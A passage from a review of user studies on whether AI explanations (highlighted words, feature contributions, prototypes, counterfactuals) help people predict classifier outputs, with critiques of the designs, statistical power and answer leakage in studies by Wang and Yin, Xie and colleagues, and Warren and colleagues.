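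Adding the list to the student's highlights seems to have helped. Workers who saw both the list and the highlights lowered BERT's confidence at test by about 9 points more than workers who saw only the highlights (margin roughly ±6). But no group saw the list alone, so it is unclear whether people also need the highlights.

### Steering a classifier without predicting it

The group with cue words was the best at changing BERT's output, but it guessed that output correctly only 55.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than the control group. This can happen because changing the output requires much less knowledge than predicting it. Suppose that, in a linear model, the words in a review that favour "fake" add up to 2.0 and the words that favour "genuine" add up to 1.7, so the output is "fake" by 0.3. A worker who knows only that "Chicago" adds 0.5 to the "fake" total can delete it and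 change the output to "genuine". The same worker cannot predict the original output, because it also depends on all the other words, and the fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected average 116 words.

Psychologists have found similar gaps with simpler systems. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reported that practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but no better at answering questions about it. *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* describes Berry and Broadbent's best-known task, in which people adjusted the number of workers in an imaginary sugar factory to keep its output near 9,000 tons, without knowing the formula that linked workers to output.

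In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* (Tikhonov and DeDeo, 2023), people exchanged emoji with a simple chatbot that had four possible messages. After 45 exchanges with the harder of two versions, people who had to choose the reply that would produce a given message were right 69 percent of the time. People who had to predict the chatbot's next message were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing between the two options. In a later experiment, people trained to control the chatbot to a set level of accuracy could also predict it, but people trained to predict it could not control it. Learning to control a system can therefore help people understand it more broadly, though perhaps only with more practice than 30 hotel reviews provide.

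The goal that Arora and colleagues set may also have limited how much workers learned about the classifier. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* cites evidence that people with a narrow goal in a new environment learn less about its overall structure. Workers earned twice as much for a flip as for a correct guess, so they had good reason to stop once they found a few words that worked.

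Arora and colleagues argue that editing is a finer measure of understanding than prediction, because people may learn a few links between words and outputs without knowing how everything combines. Editing does detect knowledge that the guessing test misses. The groups had the same live feedback at test, so the workers with cue words must have done better because of something they had learned. A developer could use that knowledge to discover that a detector treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, but people who write fake reviews could use it too.

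Changing the classifier's output this way doesn't seem enough to show that workers understand the classifier. They see the output before they edit and can try several edits while watching the confidence fall, so they don't need to foresee the effect of any edit. A stricter test would switch off the live feedback and count only each worker's first edit. That would show whether people knew in advance which change would work, which is much closer to prediction. Arora and colleagues report which words people edited first, but not how often the first edit was enough to flip the output.

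## Four explanation types on recidivism and forest data

Explanations failed to improve people's predictions both in Arora and colleagues' experiment, where workers had almost no idea what gives away a fake hotel review, and in Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' experiment, where participants could easily tell a snack from a gaming mouse. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether familiarity with the subject matters. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested for this by trying the same four types of explanation on one task that lay people think they know something about and one that they don't. One type did fairly well on the familiar task, and many did not help at all on the unfamiliar one. But the experiment was mainly about how people use a model's advice, so it is less direct evidence about simulation than the experiments above.

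### Defendants and trees

In the familiar task, people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the unfamiliar task, they judged whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. Wang and Yin chose these tasks after a pilot study in which 83 percent of participants said they knew more about the first. This figure measures how much people think they know, and many people have opinions about crime that the data would not support.

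The recidivism experiment had 782 participants and the forest experiment had 561. Participants answered a survey about their familiarity with the task and with algorithms, completed a tutorial, and then worked on 32 cases. The model was confident on some cases and not on others. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final prediction. A control group saw only the model's predictions, while the other groups also saw feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours or counterfactual explanations. A final survey tested how well participants understood the model and asked how well they thought they understood it.

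The control group is a proper baseline in Hase and Bansal's sense because its members also saw the model's predictions for 32 cases and could learn from them.

Wang and Yin extended the work in a 2022 journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which reports three randomised experiments and compares a simpler model with a more complex one.

### Where simulation comes in

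In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) describe Wang and Yin's tasks as forward simulation, which they define as predicting the system's output. The 32 cases don't fit that definition, because participants predicted what a defendant would do or which trees grew in a forest, and they saw the model's output before giving their final answer. The cases belong in what Rizzi and colleagues call system usage, in which people use a model for its original purpose.

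A test of understanding like the one in the last survey can mix several kinds of question, and only some of them involve simulation. "What would the model predict for this defendant?" tests forward simulation, and "What would it predict if she had no earlier convictions?" tests counterfactual simulation. "Which column matters most to the model?" tests neither, because someone who has looked at a ranking of the columns 32 times can answer it from memory and still be unable to predict the model's outputs. A gain in measured understanding is therefore weaker evidence that explanations help people predict the model than a gain in Hase and Bansal's tests, unless it comes from questions of the first two kinds.

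### Importance and contribution

Researchers use "feature importance" loosely. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, applies the label even to highlighted words in a text. When researchers contrast the term with "feature contribution", feature importance is usually a global explanation of how much a feature matters to the model overall. Feature contribution is then a local feature attribution, like those from LIME and SHAP, which shows how far a feature's value pushed one output up or down.

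An invented defendant shows how the four types of explanation differ. She is 23, has four earlier convictions and faces a minor charge. The model gives her a 0.60 probability of reoffending, above the threshold of 0.5. The explanations might look like this.

| Explanation | What a person might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Earlier convictions 50%, age 35%, type of charge 15% |
| Feature contribution | Starting value 0.40; four convictions +0.15; age 23 +0.10; minor charge −0.05 |
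| Nearest neighbours | Three past defendants aged 21 to 25 with three to five convictions, two of whom reoffended |
| Counterfactual explanation | "With one earlier conviction, the prediction would have been 'will not reoffend'." |

Suppose a person has to predict the model's output for a man of 50 with the same convictions and charge. The importance scores are the same for him, and they show that age matters but not in which direction. The contributions are more useful. Age 23 added 0.10, so the total without it is 0.50, exactly the threshold. To predict the output, the person still has to assume that being 50 counts against reoffending. Most people would assume this without noticing, because they already believe that young people commit most crimes.

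With the forest model, the same step is often impossible. If one type of soil adds 0.10 to the probability of spruce or fir, someone who knows nothing about trees can memorise that score but can't use it to guess the effect of a different soil.

The other two types have similar gaps. The three past defendants don't show which similarities affect the model's prediction, and the counterfactual explanation gives no information about age.

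### What the explanations achieved

Wang and Yin judged each explanation type by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when the model was uncertain, and helped them trust it when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these goals. On the recidivism task, feature contribution met more of them than the other types. Even on that task, counterfactual explanations, which are supposed to resemble how people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to help people judge when to trust the model.

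The journal article reports the same pattern, and feature contribution kept its advantage on the familiar task when the model was complex. So the advantage doesn't seem to require a model simple enough for people to roughly add up its scores in their heads.

A type that meets more goals doesn't necessarily produce a large explanation effect, since two of the three goals have nothing to do with predicting the output. The size of the groups gives some idea of what the experiments could detect. If Wang and Yin divided people equally, there were about 156 in each recidivism group and 112 in each forest group. For an 80 percent chance of a significant difference from the control group, the true difference, in standard deviations of people's scores, has to be about

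$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group. This gives 0.32 for recidivism and 0.37 for the forest. If scores varied as much between people as they did in Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation was around 15 points, those differences would be about 5 and 6 points. A short survey would probably give more variable scores, and so would miss larger effects. Even so, these experiments were far more sensitive than Hase and Bansal's, which needed a true effect of about 13 points.

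The forest experiment was slightly less sensitive than the recidivism experiment. An effect of 0.35 standard deviations would reach significance about 87 percent of the time with the recidivism groups and 75 percent with the forest groups. If several explanations had worked equally well on both tasks, the forest experiment would probably have detected at least one of them.

It is harder to show that any one explanation works better on the familiar task. Suppose feature contribution raised scores by 0.35 standard deviations on the recidivism data and 0.20 on the forest data. The first result would be clearly significant and the second would not, but the difference between them would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. A convincing comparison has to test that difference directly, and the difference must be about half a standard deviation to be detected reliably.

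The experiment also has only two tasks, and forest and criminal records differ in their columns, how predictable the outcome is, how the model combines the values, and how much people know about them. Any of these differences might make one model easier to explain than the other. Researchers would need several familiar and several unfamiliar tasks to separate the effect of familiarity from the rest. A simpler alternative would be to explain the same forest model to foresters and to lay people.

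### Learning about the model or guessing from common sense

Wang and Yin link the difference between the tasks to people's expertise in the subject, and the example of the 50-year-old defendant suggests how expertise might help. But people who know a subject may also predict a model fairly well without learning anything about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues' students may have done this on the re-arrest data, where they predicted the model fairly well before seeing any explanations.

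In its simplest form, this rival account doesn't explain Wang and Yin's result, because the control group has the same background knowledge. Suppose people already know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess the rest, with an even chance of being right. An explanation then teaches them a share $t$ of what they didn't know. The explanation effect is

$$\frac{t\,(1-k)}{2}$$

If people know none of the answers at the start and learn a fifth of them from an explanation, their accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent. If they already know 40 percent of the answers and learn a fifth of the rest, it rises from 70 to 76 percent. Explanations should therefore have smaller effects on the familiar task, where people have less to learn. For the effects to be equal, people would have to learn a third of the answers they don't know on that task.

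A subtler and more serious version of the rival account is that explanations might remind people of beliefs they already hold and lead them to apply those beliefs more consistently. Someone who sees "age" and "earlier convictions" on the screen 32 times may start answering every question with the rule that young people with long records reoffend. Suppose the model agrees with that rule for 80 percent of defendants. If the explanations make people follow the rule 85 percent of the time instead of 70, their accuracy at predicting the model rises from 62 to 71 percent, even though they have learned nothing about it. Explanations of a forest model can't have this effect, because people have no existing rule about soil to apply.

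Researchers can tell the two apart by choosing test items so that the model agrees with common sense on half of them. The people in this example would then score 50 percent both with and without explanations, while people who had learned how the model works would still improve. This is similar to balancing by model correctness, except that the items have to be balanced against what people believe, which may differ from the true label.

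Wang and Yin's design provides a good way to find cases where lay opinion and the model disagree. Participants predicted each case before they saw the model's answer, so the control group's first predictions can be used to identify these cases. If feature contribution improved understanding even there, familiarity would be helping people learn. If the improvement disappeared, most of it would be common sense. Deciding between these accounts requires separate scores for the two kinds of case, because the same total score could support either.

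Schoenegger and colleagues' results with LIME give some support to the idea that people need background knowledge to use an explanation. But knowing the subject is not enough, since Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' participants knew snacks well and gained nothing from the explanations.

### Relying on advice

Wang and Yin use 32 cases to measure whether people follow the model when they should. People commit to an answer before they see the model's advice, which *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls a two-step workflow. This lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the model. People can go wrong by rejecting good advice (undertrust) or accepting bad advice (overtrust).

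Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose the model is right on 24 of the 32 cases. A person who always follows it gets 24 right and accepts all eight of its mistakes. A person who rejects four of its mistakes and four of its correct predictions also gets 24 right.

People need different knowledge to rely on a model well than to simulate it well. A forester who knows which trees grow where can reject the model's mistakes without ever having thought about the model. Someone who can predict every output may not know which are correct, and would gain nothing from seeing the outputs.

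An explanation can help people understand a model and still make them worse at deciding when to rely on it. "Four earlier convictions, +0.15" tells a person something about how the model works, but it also sounds like a good reason to believe the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites Wang and Yin's experiment among several in which explanations made people more inclined to follow a model's wrong predictions. It also criticizes earlier research for measuring mostly final decisions and paying too little attention to how people decide whether to rely on a model. The same criticism applies to the effect of familiarity, since final decisions and total scores don't show whether a person used the explanation or their own beliefs about criminals.

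## Prototypes and similar cases as explanations

Wang and Yin's nearest-neighbour explanations and Hase and Bansal's prototypes both showed people an example and left them to work out why the model treated it as similar to the new case. Three other experiments tested examples as explanations, using recipes, short texts and insulin advice. Examples helped people recognise which group a recipe belonged to and made them more willing to follow advice, but there is much less evidence that examples help people predict a model's output.

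### Similar in which respects?

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argued that similarity is a useful idea only if one can specify the respects in which two things are similar. O'Toole and Keane (2013), in *Cognitive residues of similarity*, give everyday examples. Two objects may be similar because both are round, both can serve as a hammer, or both belong in a kitchen.

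The invented census record from the first section shows why this matters for prediction. Its prototype was a married engineer with a master's degree and a 55-hour week, whom the classifier placed "above". Suppose a test changes the executive's marital status from "married" to "never married". The altered record still resembles the engineer in occupation, education and hours. The prototype is therefore compatible with an answer of "above", which a person will give if they think the output depends on work, and with "below", which they will give if they think it depends on marriage.

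An example can be useful even if it resembles the new case in only some ways. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, point out that someone who shares our taste in horror films can help us find good ones, even if their taste in cartoons differs. But we have to know that horror is the taste we share. If an explanation doesn't identify which similarities matter, people have to rely on their own judgment of similarity, which works only if the model measures similarity in much the same way.

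### When a classifier's neighbours look wrong to people

A neural network turns each image into a point, and an image's nearest neighbours are the training images whose points are closest to its own. Training on category labels pushes the categories apart but does not ensure that images people find similar end up close together. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, measured how much this matters. They showed crowd workers a picture of a butterfly or moth next to one example from each category, and asked which category the picture belonged to. Other workers did the same with chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. The workers did not see the classifier's output.

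Liu and colleagues chose the examples in three ways. They used the nearest neighbours of an ordinary classifier, random images, or the nearest neighbours of a classifier they had also trained on people's judgements of similarity. For this extra training, they asked people which of two images looked more like a third, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\max\bigl(d(x^r, x^+) - d(x^r, x^-) + 1,\; 0\bigr)$$

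$x^r$ is the reference image, $x^+$ is the image people picked as more similar, $x^-$ is the other image, and $d$ is the distance between two images' points. The penalty is zero only when $x^+$ is at least one unit closer to $x^r$ than $x^-$ is.

| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth: correct (%) | Chest X-ray: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's nearest neighbours | 60.5 | 63.8 |
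| At random | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours after training on human judgements | 95.3 | 79.1 |

The ordinary classifiers were right on more than 97 percent of images, yet on butterflies and moths their nearest neighbours helped people less than random examples did. The problem was probably the example from the wrong category. When workers compared the two classifiers' examples from the right category, they judged the retrained classifier's example more similar only 53 percent of the time. When Liu and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier's nearest example from the wrong category with its furthest, workers' accuracy rose from 60.5 to 79.5 percent.

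Liu and colleagues reject using a separate model of human similarity to choose examples. Such a model would easily find examples that look right to people, but they would not reflect how the classifier reached its output, and showing them would be "persuasion rather than justification". The workers in the experiment classified images rather than predicting a model's output, so it doesn't measure simulation. But people deciding whether an altered input still resembles a prototype make the same kind of judgement and can go wrong in the same way.

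The mismatch also affects models with prototypes built in. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), people rated how similar parts of bird photographs were to the prototypes that two classifiers, ProtoTree and ProtoPNet, had matched them with. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, which is close to zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were negative in both tasks, but not significantly.

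### Assigning recipes to groups

Kim, Rudin and Shah's Bayesian Case Model sorts data into groups without using labels. It describes each group by a prototype (a real item from the data) and a "subspace" (the set of features that matter for membership). In a collection of recipes, for example, it found a chili group whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato.

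The subspace supplies the respects that a bare example lacks. For each feature of a group, the model gives every possible value $v$ a weight:

$$g(v) = \lambda\,\bigl(1 + c\,\mathbf{1}[\omega = 1 \text{ and } p = v]\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the prototype's value for the feature, $\omega$ is 1 if the feature belongs to the subspace and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Kim, Rudin and Shah illustrate the model with cartoon faces, using $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$. Suppose faces come in three colours and the prototype is green. If colour belongs to the group's subspace, green has a weight of 51 and the other colours have 1 each, so about 96 percent of the group's faces should be green. Otherwise, all three colours are equally likely.

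To test whether people could use the prototypes, Kim, Rudin and Shah asked 24 people to classify 16 recipes each, choosing one of four to six groups for every recipe. Participants saw a recipe's ingredients but not its name or instructions. For eight recipes, the researchers described each group by the ingredients of its prototype. For the other eight, they listed the group's top ingredients according to a topic model, a standard method that describes a group by how often each feature occurs in it. Both kinds of list were the same length, and half the participants started with the prototypes while the other half started with the topic model's lists.

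People assigned 85.9 percent of recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3 percent with the topic model's lists. They gave 192 answers with each, and the difference of 28 correct answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. People took about the same time with both, 32 seconds per recipe on average, and did not significantly prefer either. They did not seem to notice that they had done better with prototypes.

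One likely reason is that the ingredients of a real dish go together. A person who sees beer, chili powder and tomato in one recipe can recognise chili and compare the new recipe with what they know about it. A list of frequent ingredients may be harder to recognise as a dish. If so, the prototype helped mainly by reminding people of a kind of dish they already knew.

The scoring makes it impossible to tell this apart from learning about the model. One of the researchers and an independent analyst decided the correct group for each recipe, and both models had put each recipe in its correct group. A participant who ignored the models and recognised the dishes would therefore have scored 100 percent. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, which would have been hard to arrange because people need some description of the groups to choose between them. The 14.6-point difference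 therefore compares two ways of describing a group, and is not an explanation effect in the sense used for the other experiments.

The participants did not see the subspaces either. Showing the same prototypes with and without the important ingredients marked would have tested directly whether people need to know which ingredients a new recipe should share with a prototype.

### Matched reviews next to the text being predicted

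In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) asked people to predict a model's output. They added a layer of prototypes to language models such as BERT. The model calculates how close an input is to each prototype and combines these similarities into a score for each label. To make a prototype readable, Xie and colleagues replaced it with the closest training text that has the same label.

They tested the explanations on two datasets. SST-2 contains snippets from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the model predicts whether the sentence contains the answer. Three crowd workers saw 50 examples from each dataset, each with its five most similar prototypes. For comparison, workers also saw random prototypes or a feature attribution from LIME, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards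 negative signals as it works back through the network.

| Explanation | SST-2: model's outputs matched (%) | QNLI: model's outputs matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Most similar prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that prototypes help workers replicate the model's decisions better than the other methods do. But the lead over LIME is 2.7 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on QNLI, which is less than the margin of error of about 7 points that 150 answers per method would give. Some of the reported percentages aren't possible with exactly 150 answers, so there may have been more, but even with 300 the margin of error would be about 5 points.

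A bigger problem is that the explanations leaked the model's output. Workers saw the explanation for the same text whose output they had to predict, and each matched review came with its label. In one sample questionnaire, the text was "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002". Below it were five matched reviews, including "utterly absorbing", all marked positive. Workers read that the model had reached its decision by matching the text with these reviews, and then had to say what the decision was. They could answer "positive" by looking only at the labels.

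The random prototypes are a poor baseline for the same reason. One sample questionnaire with random prototypes asked for the sentiment of a review that praised "a superb performance". Three of the five matched reviews were negative, yet the questionnaire described them as reviews the model considered similar. Workers who followed the majority label would agree with the model about half the time, which is roughly what the table shows. The gap of more than 40 points between random and real prototypes may therefore reflect little more than whether the labels were informative. Nguyen's random highlights seem to have misled people in a similar way.

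In the sample questionnaires, workers also answered different questions: those shown prototypes had to say what the model decided, while those shown feature attributions had to choose the sentiment that the review expressed. This makes the comparison less fair, though the two questions usually had the same answer. Xie and colleagues used their most accurate models, which were right about 97 percent of the time on SST-2 and 95 percent on QNLI. On 50 typical examples, the model would have made only two or three mistakes. By labelling every text correctly, workers could have matched the model more often than any group in the table did. Choosing equal numbers of examples that the model got right and wrong would have prevented this.

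In another condition, workers saw the model's output along with the prototypes, so a high score at matching the output would show only that they could copy it. The condition is more useful as a test of whether workers rely on the output, because Xie and colleagues also compared the workers' answers with the true labels. The answers were slightly less accurate than when workers saw only the prototypes. Xie and colleagues attribute this to workers repeating the model's mistakes, which is plausible, but the model made so few mistakes that the evidence is weak.

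### Rules and examples for insulin advice

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, avoided leakage by testing people on new situations without explanations. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and using a program that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. The fictitious program followed six fixed rules. For example, it advised a lower dose before more than 17 minutes of exercise and a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep. Water, caffeine and mood did not affect its advice.

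The researchers wrote both the rule-based and the example-based explanations themselves, and each contrasted the advice with an alternative. A rule might be that the dose is lower because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have been normal above 30. An example-based explanation might be that it is 8 degrees now, that the same advice proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees, and that a normal dose proved correct two months ago at 31. Readers can learn from the rule where the advice changes, but from the examples only that it changes somewhere between 7 and 31 degrees.

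The first experiment measured understanding in 45 participants, who saw rules, examples or no explanations while they worked through 18 situations. They then predicted the program's advice in 30 new situations and, from the three factors described in each, picked the one that had decided the advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions (p = .264). Rules made people better at naming the decisive factor, while examples made no detectable difference. Compared with people who had seen no explanations, those who had seen rules also felt that they understood the program better, but across all participants this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

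With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, about one standard deviation or more by the formula used above for Wang and Yin's experiment. Van der Waa and colleagues also suspect that the advice was too intuitive, since people without explanations already named the decisive factor nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Several participants said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations. The researchers add that people who saw examples might have needed more than 18 situations to work out where the advice changes.

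The second experiment, with 45 different people, measured persuasion and task performance. Some of the program's thresholds were now wrong. For example, it advised a lower dose only for more than 20 minutes of exercise, although the correct limit was still 17. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time. In the first 18 situations, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In the next 30, they saw the program's advice and then chose a dose. Participants in the explanation groups also saw an explanation of the advice.

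People followed the advice more often when it came with examples (p < .001) or rules (p = .049) than when it came with no explanation, although the result for rules depends on leaving out one participant who rarely followed the advice. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = .068). Unlike the rules, the examples included a statement that the same advice had "proved to be correct" before, so it is unclear whether people responded to the similar case itself or to the advice's good track record.

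Task performance, the share of correct doses, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .192). It was highest with examples, but following the advice more often could produce a small gain by itself. Suppose someone follows the advice in six more of the 30 situations but is no better at spotting mistakes. About four of those six pieces of advice will be right and two wrong, so the person makes two more correct decisions overall, a gain of nearly 7 percentage points.

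### Predicting a model, recognising a category or accepting advice

The experiments differ most in what people had in front of them when they answered, and in what counted as a correct answer.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Were examples on display? | Result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Rudin and Shah | Assign a recipe to a group | Yes | 85.9% correct, against 71.3% with ingredient lists |
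| Xie and colleagues | Name the model's output for a text | Yes, with their labels | 90 to 92% correct, against 78 to 90% with feature attributions |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, first experiment | Predict advice in a new situation | No | No detectable gain |
| Van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | Choose a dose after seeing advice | Yes | More advice followed, no detectable gain in correct doses |

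Only the first insulin experiment is a sound test of whether people can predict a system from what they learned earlier, and it is too small to rule out a useful gain. Hase and Bansal's uncertain counterfactual result for prototypes suggests that examples may still help people predict a model while the examples are visible. Xie and colleagues' test can't confirm this benefit because the labels revealed the answer.

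There is a better case for using examples to help people recognize what kind of thing a group contains. Examples can do this quickly if the group matches a category people already know, which could help someone explore a large collection of documents. They are less useful for finding a classifier's errors, because these often occur where the classifier's categories differ from people's.

Examples also make people more inclined to accept a system's output, which is a risk when the system is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues found that people who saw prototype explanations believed 54 percent of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 63 percent of ProtoTree's. Their study had no group that judged the predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the prototypes contributed. The insulin experiment did have a group without explanations, and that group followed the system's advice least.

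## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

The contrasting examples in the insulin experiment left a wide range in which the advice could change. A counterfactual explanation narrows that range by giving the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the output. People tend to like these explanations, but in experiments the explanations improved predictions of a system's output by a few percentage points at best. Most of these experiments used a simple formula instead of a trained classifier.

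### Finding the smallest change

A program that looks for a counterfactual explanation usually solves some version of this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad x+\delta \in P, \quad \delta \in F$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ is a change to it and $f$ gives the classifier's output. The goal is to find the smallest change that leads to a different output. Many methods also require the changed record to be plausible (in the set $P$) and the change to be one a person could make (in the set $F$), which rules out changes such as lowering a person's age.

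To find a change that would alter the decision, Hase and Bansal's decision-boundary method picked from random variations of the input, while Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, changed one column step by step until the output flipped.

The result depends heavily on how the designer measures the size of a change. For the invented census record, the designer has to decide whether working ten fewer hours is a smaller change than having one less level of education. The smallest change may also involve something the person cannot alter. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) therefore generates several different counterfactual explanations for the same decision.

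A counterfactual explanation shows someone trying to predict the classifier roughly where one point lies on the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different outputs. This leaves much of the boundary unknown. In one of Warren and colleagues' sample records, Sarah weighs 64 kg and drank 4 units of alcohol over 90 minutes. An app classifies her as over the legal limit for driving, with the explanation that she would have been under it if she had drunk 3 units.

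The app uses the Widmark equation, a common approximation of blood alcohol. Leaving out the effect of food, the equation is roughly

$$c = \frac{100\,A}{r\,W} - \beta t$$

where $c$ is the blood alcohol level in percent, $A$ is the alcohol in grams, $W$ is body weight in grams and $t$ is the time in hours. The constant $r$ is about 0.55 for women and 0.68 for men, and $\beta$, the rate at which the body clears alcohol, is about 0.015 per hour. If a unit contains 10 grams of alcohol, Sarah's level is 0.091, above the limit of 0.08. With 3 units it would be 0.063. The boundary for her lies at about 3.6 units.

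A cruder app that classifies anyone who has drunk 4 or more units as over the limit would produce the same explanation for Sarah, but the two apps would respond differently to other changes.

| Sarah's record | Widmark equation | Cruder app |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.091, over | Over |
| 3 units instead of 4 | 0.063, under | Under |
| 80 kg instead of 64 | 0.068, under | Over |
| Man instead of woman | 0.069, under | Over |
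| 3 hours instead of 90 minutes | 0.069, under | Over |

A person who has seen only this explanation cannot know which app they are dealing with, and might well conclude that 4 units is too many for everybody. Even if the boundary were flat, it would take five well-chosen points to fix its position in a table with five columns, so people have to remember and combine several explanations. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) notes that most uses of counterfactual explanations assume a single prediction about a single case, and suggests that user studies may have had mixed results because they applied these explanations in situations they don't suit.

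### Predicting who is over the limit

Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations but have rarely tested them on people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21 percent of which included a test with users.

For their own experiment, they recruited 127 people online to try the app, which they called SafeLimit. The app used five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full or empty stomach. In the training phase, participants judged whether each of 40 people was over or under the limit, and saw the app's output after each answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank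 4 units." The control group saw only the output. Everyone then predicted the app's output for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations.

Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. Each scale had eight statements rated from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 8 to 40. The accuracy figures combine the two phases.

| Explanation | People | Correct (%) | Satisfaction | Trust |
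|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 43 | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 points (p = .003), or fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The standard deviations in the paper imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 8 points. The 2.4-point effect of causal explanations was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two kinds of explanation (p = .245).

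One strength of the experiment is that people answered each item before they saw its explanation, so the explanations could not reveal the answer. The control group also got the same feedback on the same items, and the effect did not differ detectably between the training and test phases. One weakness is that participants in training could choose "Don't know", which counted as wrong, so a group that chose it less often would score higher even if it had learned nothing more about the app.

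A more important limitation is that SafeLimit used a fixed formula, not a trained classifier. The formula also defined who was over the limit, so the app was never wrong, and the researchers could not balance the items by model correctness. Someone who learned more about alcohol would have improved as much as someone who learned about the app. A trained classifier makes mistakes, and its boundary may be much less regular than that of a formula in which every column always pushes the output in the same direction. The 4.6-point gain is decent evidence that people can learn a simple rule slightly better with counterfactual explanations, but it could easily be smaller with a classifier like the ones in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

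The two kinds of explanation differed much more clearly in people's ratings than in their accuracy. People who saw counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction about 5 points higher and their trust about 6 points higher than people who saw causal ones. The counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the control group on either scale, so people may mainly have disliked the causal explanations. A causal explanation such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" adds little to a table that already lists 4 units.

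*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings by 206 people and found that satisfaction with a counterfactual explanation depended most on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people believed it would work. These qualities may have little to do with prediction, because a person can find one change feasible without knowing how other changes would affect the classifier's decision.

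### Columns with two values and columns with many

Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features, which have a fixed set of values, with continuous ones, which are amounts. The categorical features were gender and stomach fullness, with two values each, and the continuous ones were units, weight and duration. Each item concerned one of these five features, and changing that feature alone would have flipped the output.

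People did better on the items about categorical features. Between training and test, their accuracy rose by half a standard deviation on the gender items and 0.39 of one on the stomach items, but did not change significantly on the others. The researchers think people find it easier to keep track of two values than of many. In their materials, duration had 60 values and weight had 36.

Accuracy on the categorical items rose in every group, including the control group, which saw no explanations, so an advantage specific to counterfactual explanations cannot account for the result. There is still good reason to expect counterfactual explanations to work better for categorical columns. If a column has only two values, one explanation covers the only possible change to that column for a given record, whereas for weight it covers one change out of dozens.

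The choice of items offers a simpler reason. According to the Widmark equation, a woman has a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight who drank the same amount. If changing only the person's gender flips the output, the woman must be over the limit and the man under it. All the gender items therefore follow one rule, and the stomach items follow another (empty means over, full means under). In the test phase, a prompt also told participants which column to consider, for example "Given this person's WEIGHT, please make a judgment about their blood alcohol level." Anyone who followed the prompt could have answered every gender and stomach item correctly without looking at the other four columns. No such rule works for weight, since a person of 70 kg might be on either side of the limit.

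Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two more experiments, with 136 and 211 people. It again finds that people understand explanations about categorical features more easily and that counterfactual explanations "slightly improve upon" causal ones. It proposes a method that generates counterfactual explanations about categorical features only. The first experiment suggests that much of the advantage of categorical features may come from the items rather than the explanations, which would weaken the case for this method.

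### The same app with unfamiliar column names

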